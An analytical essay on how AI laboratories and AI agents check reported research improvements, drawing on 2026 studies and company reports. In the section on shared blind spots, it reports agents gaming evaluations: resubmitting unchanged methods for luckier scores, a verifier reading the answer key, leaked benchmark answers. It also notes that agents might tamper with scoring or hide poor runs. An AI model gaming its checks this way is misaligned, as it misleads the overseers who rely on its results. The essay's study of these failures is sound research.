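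Checking a reported improvement involves re-running the code and recomputing the numbers, finding errors in the argument or analysis, and judging whether the idea or result is worth pursuing. An AI system may do one of these well and another badly.

### Re-running code and recomputing numbers

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 autonomous agents for twelve weeks in 2026. The agents shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so an agent could check a result by running code. Maier (2026) summarises the paper in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

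The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from these files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This rules out invented or miscopied numbers in those claims, a common problem in some of the AI-written papers described earlier. But the audit reuses the output of the original run, so it cannot show whether a result came from a lucky seed. Checking for that requires training the model again, which takes as much compute for an AI checker as for a human one.

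Reading the code also worked well. One laboratory founded a journal run by agents, whose referees normally saw only the text of a submission. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor's warning led a second agent to check its own paper and withdraw it, because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, the experiment's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

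The text-only referees cost $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or less than four cents each. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Ahmad and colleagues also gave 21 text-only judges a simple sanity check using text with its words scrambled, and all 21 failed.

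The referees' objections were still useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major objections overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. An objection from a text-only referee is therefore much like an agent's idea for an improvement. Both are very easy to produce and often wrong, so somebody has to run an experiment to check them.

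The agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. A test with few runs often misses a real gain, so a laboratory that believed these abstracts would abandon good ideas. Agents also once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, where it mistook its own faulty set-up for a finding.

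Two Gemini models, which also saw only the text, rated how well papers' claims fitted their evidence. They scored the agents' papers about two points out of ten higher than matched human preprints. But the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Because text-only judges did so badly on scrambled text, the Gemini ratings are weak evidence that the agents' claims were sound.

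### Finding errors in an analysis

The most detailed measurements of error detection come from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe a project in which AI wrote 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, too many for skilled people to review. To test whether AI could review them, they created an error classification called CRED and built a benchmark from papers with planted errors. The main measure is recall, the share of planted errors that a checker finds.

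The first reasoning models found about 30% of errors. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, found 99%. The lowest price of a checker that finds half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as bad papers often do. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip. With an expert's help, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of a checker's objections that are correct, but they used an older model, Codex 5.5. The model with near-perfect recall therefore has no matching precision figure.

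A laboratory needs both figures. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent finds a real improvement in 10% of its projects and reports a false one in half of the others. Suppose also that a checker catches a share *d* of the false reports and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the real improvements. The hit rate among the reports that pass is then

*h* = *q*(1 − *f*)/[*q*(1 − *f*) + *m*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)]

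with *q* = 10% and *m* = 50%. The table uses the text-only referees' results for one row, counting the corrected drafts as sound, and invented values for the last two.

| Checker | False reports caught | Real improvements rejected | Hit rate | Confirmations per real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 18% | 5.5 |
| Text-only referees | 69% | 63% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Invented, moderate recall | 80% | 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
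| Invented, recall as on CRED | 99% | 10% | 95% | 1.05 |

The text-only referees would hardly raise the hit rate and would reject most of the real improvements. The checker with 99% recall on planted errors in economics would nearly eliminate wasted confirmation runs if it did as well on false improvements in AI training.

Skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to detecting false gains in model training. A careful reader can find a planted error in the paper, but a false gain may leave no visible mistake, because the code can be correct and the analysis standard while the winning run just had a good seed. Other causes, such as leaked validation data or an untuned baseline, do show up in the code and logs, and a strong checker should catch many of them. The 16 faulty drafts in the 936-agent study offer a similar test on machine learning papers, but 16 are too few to measure progress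 from one model to the next.

### Certifying a discovery

An agent's result can be correct and useful even if its experiments contributed nothing to it. For example, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in InnovationEval by partly reimplementing a published method. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit, the Discovery Certification Protocol, to distinguish results that depended on the agent's experiments from those that didn't. The agent's team must register the model, the budget, the available information and the statistical tests in advance.

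The audit begins by measuring the result on sealed data. To pass, the result must beat the baseline by a minimum useful margin even at the lower end of its confidence interval. Fresh copies of the agent then try to match the result. They get the same starting information, the same budget and any web pages the first agent read, but not its notes or any new measurements. If one copy reaches about the same score by any legitimate method, the protocol rejects the claim that the result depended on the research.

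If none of *n* copies succeeds, the chance that a new copy would succeed is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 96 copies and α = 1%, this limit is 4.7%, just under the protocol's threshold of 5%. An optional last stage measures how much the feedback helped by comparing agents that receive true experimental results with agents that receive uninformative messages.

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two small datasets, one on yachts and one on radar signals. For each, the agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 versions of a prediction program performed. It started with two entries, chose eight more to measure and predicted the remaining six. None of the 96 copies matched the agent on either dataset, but they had little chance, since they had to guess 14 entries from two. When new agents could take measurements, only 9 of 30 reached the original score on the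 yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, so the original agent's results were partly luck.

The feedback stage was inconclusive on both datasets, and Ning and colleagues issued no formal certificates. A certificate would require an independent body to approve the comparison, hold the sealed data and countersign the records. A program can recompute the verdict from those records, but people still have to decide what counts as a fair test.

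Applying the protocol to model training would take much more compute. The copies cannot run experiments, but the auditors must train a model to score each copy's proposed method. If each training run were the size of Hugging Face's screening run, 96 scores would take about 28,000 GPU-hours with one seed each, a tenth of what the main SmolLM3 run used. A company that only wants a better model could reasonably stop after the sealed test, since it gets the improvement wherever the idea came from. The later stages matter more to a company deciding whether its agents can do new research.

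### Choosing between ideas

The more a laboratory wants AI to replace its senior researchers, the more it needs AI that can judge which ideas are worth testing. Baig, Joren and Benton measured this ability in *TASTE* (August 2026) for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The scoring took about 90 hours of the researchers' time.

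Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They treated the proposal that researcher preferred as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with these answers about 77% of the time, while the 19 models tested chose correctly from about 41% to 60% of the time.

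Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 60%, but chance alone could produce a top score that high. The score of a model that guesses at random on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount in a second format where it rated one proposal at a time, which suggests some real skill.

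According to the blog post accompanying *TASTE*, Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about four right of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points. These figures are rough because there are only 18 such pairs, but a laboratory choosing between several proposals for one problem has to make this kind of comparison.

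Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance, including those released after it. *TASTE* therefore gives no sign of the steady improvement that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found in error detection.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested AI models separately on choosing a political science question and on designing a study to answer it. The newest models designed better studies than those in the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The paper also cites broader analyses of "experimental research taste", which report that AI's ability to direct its own research doubles every three months and already exceeds that of human experts.

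LLMs are also unreliable judges of novelty. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation set-up can produce very different verdicts. If an automated laboratory uses an LLM judge to filter its agents' ideas, as Prime Intellect did in one of its speedrun experiments, the wording of the judge's instructions may partly determine which ideas pass.

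### Ten measurable failures

Agents can make up for weak judgment by trying many ideas, provided that each test is quick and reliable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in the same month as *TASTE*, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery of the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and reading one another's results.

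Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, so testing 150 methods took roughly 75 GPU-hours, a quarter of one Hugging Face screening run. The main score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were excluded.

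Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false gains. Agents never saw the benchmark questions and did not know that a further, hidden benchmark existed. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. Other copies of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied a stronger model or differed from the written description.

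For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for two further tests, so that method's hidden score is no longer an unbiased estimate. They ran Petri, an automated audit that puts the model through simulated conversations. No agent or researcher had used Petri to select these methods, and behaviour improved on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

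To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, so luck inflated it.

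Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a human idea to start from and 30 times without one, and the human ideas did not improve the results. For problems of this kind, people probably contributed most by choosing and validating the benchmarks. *TASTE* tests judgment before any experiment, whereas these agents could be wrong 149 times out of 150 and still succeed. A laboratory that can run only 20 confirmations a month cannot rely on so many failed attempts.

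In an early extension, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a much larger and more capable model than the others. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The true gap is probably larger, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score and 65% was the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

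### When the checker and the author are the same model

Two checkers catch more errors than one only if they miss different errors. If each misses a share *u* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*u*² + ρ*u*(1 − *u*)

If each checker misses 20% of mistakes (*u* = 20%), two independent checkers would both miss 4%. With a correlation ρ of 0.5 they would both miss 12%, and with perfect correlation they would both miss 20%, the same as one checker. The same formula applies when an author overlooks a mistake and a checker has to find it. ρ may be high when the author and the checker are the same model.

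Two studies suggest that agents running on the same or related models often share weaknesses. Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots, and about two thirds of the 936 agents in that study ran on Claude models. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small, inexpensive experiments. A team of agents running the same model did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent, and the agents were worse at judging their own proposals.

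Gusev and Bernal Neira had a new agent review every result, so the reviewer didn't inherit the author's reasoning. But the reviewer has the same training, so it may still make the same mistakes. Using different models should help more. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups of checkers built largely from open-weight models were very cost-effective, though they compared the groups on cost and recall, not on how strongly the checkers' errors correlated.

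Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to write the methods, approve the code and confirm suspected cheating. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. This is a minimum because it excludes any cheating they missed. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

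The benchmark scores are better protection than the monitors. A method that does nothing will usually fail on a hidden benchmark, even if another copy of Opus 4.8 judges that it works. The danger is greatest where there is no such test and the checker's judgment is the only evidence, as with *TASTE*. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder to get a high score might tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs.

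### Training a checker when results arrive late

A laboratory could try to train a better judge of ideas, but training needs many examples with known outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used citations as the outcome and trained a judge on 700,000 matched pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair would receive more. The judge beat GPT-5.2. Citations are plentiful, but they arrive late and reflect fashion and authors' reputations as well as quality.

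An AI judge of training methods has to predict whether a change will help in a frontier-scale run. A laboratory that runs confirmation tests on 20 ideas a month would collect only 240 outcomes a year, all from ideas that someone had already judged worth testing. The final run adds little information about each change because it combines many at once. By the time the laboratory had thousands of examples, its baseline would have changed, and a judge trained on the old examples might favour ideas that no longer help.

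Small experiments produce far more examples for training a judge. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and finding short measurements that predict the results of long experiments. They suggest this because some failures appear only over days of work by an agent, and they expect slower progress on these failures, which would take many long runs to measure. However, a judge trained on small experiments would learn what works at that size, so it would misjudge changes that help only at scale. Baig, discussing the *TASTE* results with critics, is unsure whether skill gained on problems with clear scores will carry over to problems without them.

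Another approach is to train on the verdicts of an AI judge that scores research against a detailed list of criteria. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people ranked attempts at a task where such a judge and a simpler one disagreed. They agreed with the criteria-based judge in 63% of disputed pairs, which was not significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.109). If that judge is only slightly better than the simpler one, training against it may teach an agent to exploit its mistakes.

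### Experts also disagree

People are not a very good standard either. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, only their strongly confident judgments were clearly better than chance, at 68%, and the 77% figure further limits those to pairs with large differences in score. *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 1,099 machine learning proposals by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses conference reviewers' soundness scores as its standard, so it includes any mistakes those reviewers made.

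A critic of *TASTE* pointed out that the people discussed their judgments and the models did not. The *TASTE* team accepted that the models had done worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, not worse than researchers in general, but argued that reasoning models should be able to use their thinking time well enough without a discussion. Another critic noted that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither the people nor the models had done their best.

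Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements they analysed to one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A careful AI assistant could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, which an experiment could sometimes settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and no experiment can show who was right.

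So a model that fails to match experts on an average pair has not necessarily judged badly. But in the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, a confident expert saw a clear difference and others mostly agreed, and most models still did no better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI research proposals. It checked whether the proposals matched the research that people later chose to do, but did not count a mismatch as an error. Experts who did not know which were which still judged the unmatched AI proposals to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

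A laboratory wants a higher hit rate, and agreement with experts is a proxy for that. The laboratory could measure hit rates directly by having an AI judge and its senior researchers each choose ten ideas from the same pool, then running confirmation tests on all twenty without telling the testers who chose which. But if the researchers' hit rate were 10% and the AI's 20%, detecting the difference with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate would require about 200 ideas from each, which would take up 20 months of the laboratory's confirmation capacity.

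## How AI companies check improvements, and what their researchers report

AI companies have the best records of which ideas survived testing, but they publish little from them. Outsiders have to piece the process together from interviews, a few detailed accounts of training runs, and the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 about their own research.

### From a small test to the main run

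OpenAI says much of its research aims to get improvements into its core models. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. OpenAI does not say how large the tests are or what share of ideas pass them.

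Smaller developers have published more detail. Hugging Face's screening runs were about a thousandth the size of its main run, and so were the largest runs in Microsoft AI's comparison of mixture-of-experts designs. Companies may follow such tests with a de-risking run, a large run that combines the planned changes, to find problems while there is still time to fix them. In OpenAI's public discussion of GPT-4.5, Alex Paino said the company had started preparing about two years earlier and had done a large de-risking run. Such a run can show whether the changes work together, but if the result disappoints, the team still has to work out which change is responsible.

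In a 2024 podcast interview, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why companies keep training very large models instead of using all their compute for small experiments. Every pretraining team has to divide its compute between research and scaling up its best method. A team that did only research could collect changes that save compute in small models and end up with a recipe that fails in large ones. Douglas said of big runs that "you get information there that you don't get otherwise".

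On this account, a frontier-scale run also confirms the recipe as a whole, and the company would have paid for the run anyway because it needs the model. But the run combines many changes, so the company still has to vet each one in smaller runs.

Outsiders can only guess how large those runs are at the biggest companies. One view is that companies confirm a change works in runs at least 1/100 of the final scale. The published tests by Hugging Face and Microsoft AI were mostly smaller than that, though bigger companies may be more cautious.

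Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Under such a rule, a test run one hundredth of that size would use at most 10^24 FLOPs, ten times as much as Moonshot's Moonlight. At the speed of Hugging Face's screening run, that is about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Testing 20 changes a month with one run each would cost about $44 million a month, which a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute could afford. Detecting a gain as large as the run-to-run variation takes 13 runs for each change, which would cost about $570 million a month, and the company could hardly afford that. If the guess is right, companies must rely on single runs at that size and use smaller runs to deal with noise.

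Companies also have to measure their overall algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they do so every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so the measured gains should come mostly from new ideas. An estimate that covers a decade, like the one Gundlach and colleagues examined, also includes old ideas whose benefits increased as runs got larger. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess about their practice.

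### How companies divide their research compute

Experiments and debugging took 37% of the compute for SmolLM3, and the main run took the rest. This share seems to be higher at large companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people can oversee the AI's actions.

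These shares are only an upper limit on the compute that confirmation takes, because "experiments" also include first explorations of an idea, failed runs and debugging. The actual share matters. If confirmation takes a share *x* of research compute, a company could do 1/(1 − *x*) times as much of everything else if confirmation took none. That is 1.25 times as much if *x* is 20%, and 2.5 times if *x* is 60%.

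The SmolLM3 budget of 161,280 GPU-hours equals about 560 screening runs. At 13 runs per idea, that would be enough to test about 43 ideas for a gain as large as the noise, with nothing left for exploring new ones. A team with a similar budget has to accept weaker evidence for most of its choices.

OpenAI's restrictions on its own research in August 2026 provide some evidence that experiments compete for compute. On August 7, the company limited where researchers could run its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in these workloads, and that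 the total fell by about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which fits the backlog that one of Forethought's interviewees described two years earlier. But the chips staying busy doesn't prove that the substitute experiments were worth as much, because researchers with a free allocation will probably find something to run on it.

In an interview, Douglas estimated off the cuff that Google's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. If speed grows as a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.7, and doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast. He gave this estimate before coding agents could do much of the work.

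### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI published its first account in September 2026. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than people's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly over that time.

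OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Agents seem to have removed the obstacle of getting technical help. Researchers now post fewer requests for it in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

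Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. People also set research priorities, evaluated the results, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could make the success rates too high if research tasks, whose results are often ambiguous, were excluded more often than routine coding.

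In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers also complained that the agents' analysis was often faulty. Ahmad et al. and Epoch AI similarly saw agents do better at running experiments than at interpreting the results.

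The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence about checking improvements. An agent monitoring a run has to notice when the loss jumps or a machine crashes, and these events are visible as they happen. It is harder to tell whether a finished run beat its baseline because of the new idea or a lucky seed, and the monitoring data may not contain the answer.

The November report also suggests that agents' work is not yet close to free. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and according to Udinmwen, top researchers used up to $23,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would pay for about four of Hugging Face's screening runs. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its models, so its agents cost less relative to experiments than this comparison implies, but they use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

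### Why experiment counts do not measure confirmed improvements

Suppose again that a laboratory gets two improvements a month from 20 confirmation runs, and that it runs 100 experiments a month in all. If agents help it run 300, and all the extra ones are screening runs, it still does 20 confirmations. Even if screening more ideas raises the hit rate from 10% to 15%, the laboratory gets only three improvements a month, a 50% increase from three times as many experiments.

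The count can also rise without any benefit. A program that crashes and restarts may appear as two experiments. So may an experiment that an agent reruns to get a higher score by chance, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in InnovationEval. A researcher can split one large test into ten small ones. A simple count also treats a 20-minute test the same as a run that uses thousands of chips for a week.

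Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not successful experiments or better models. OpenAI warns that measures of agent activity are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these measures. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and says compute may also become more of a limit.

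A more informative figure would be the number of changes a company adopted that still helped when re-tested, along with the compute used to confirm them. A company could calculate this from its own records, at least for changes tested at small scale. Re-testing would take extra compute, which is one reason companies might not do it routinely.

### Anthropic's evidence of a speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat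 lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

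The largest gains came on tasks with a fixed measure. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster.

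Another Anthropic experiment shows that a gain on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

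Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

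These moments favour the model, because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher's decision had room for improvement. On 127 other moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both results hold generally, more than about two thirds of a researcher's decisions would need to have room for improvement before always following the model led to a better next step more often than a worse one. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a meaningful sign of progress, because it compares models on the same moments.

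Anthropic's account of its bottlenecks mostly supports the idea that checking limits progress. As Claude wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. People are still better at deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic has begun to automate some of the checking, and it estimates that having Claude review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But people eventually notice bugs that bring down a website, and they may never notice that a training change is worthless.

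### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

The speed at which a company's models improve is a better measure than code or experiments, because a false gain doesn't make a model better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an estimate of this speed by METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

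The estimated increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

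A real doubling could still fit the bottleneck claim if Anthropic had enough compute for more confirmation runs than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in experiment compute may explain much of it. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. His model attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate depends on his assumption about how labour and compute combine, and on Anthropic having increased its experiment compute as much as the model predicts.

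Second-hand comments from staff suggest the same thing. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. If these quotations are accurate, agents have made it easy to generate and code experiments, and running and choosing them now matters more.

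Commercial interests could bias these accounts in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment, and investors may value a company more if they believe its research is accelerating. But faster progress also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, and admitting that it has crossed the threshold creates obligations. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The filing is probably more reliable than a promotional essay, because these obligations give Anthropic a reason not to exaggerate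 and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

### Kaplan on loss and compute

Loss is an attractive measure of progress from one model to the next because it is precise. Companies often express it as perplexity, its exponential. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

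Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit if used alone. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also shift a model's loss by changing how they train or evaluate it, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels.

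oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
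| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A lab that judged changes by loss alone would have missed most of the improvement in o1 and o3 and ranked GPT-4.5 first.

Perplexity is precise enough to make small experiments informative, but it captures only part of progress. Laboratories have to confirm changes to reinforcement learning on noisier benchmarks, which affects the resources needed for confirmation. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast over time as they did for the best open-weight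 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Someone who looked only at perplexity would therefore have missed about half of the progress in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which let models become more capable with the same compute or less.

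Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although these statements could suggest that it matters less than people think. Both can be true if companies use a lot of compute to find and test better algorithms, and comparatively little to train the final model with them. A smaller final run also makes improvements easier to confirm, because a test of a given size is closer to the scale of that run. The statements don't include figures for experiment compute, so they don't show how much testing each algorithmic gain took.

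### What researchers said in interviews

Two sets of interviews preceded most of this evidence. David Owen of Epoch AI published the first in 2024. He asked AI experts what tasks AI research consists of, how to test whether AI systems can do them, and when AI might automate the work. For the second, Forethought asked what would happen after complete automation, so its interviews bear more directly on bottlenecks.

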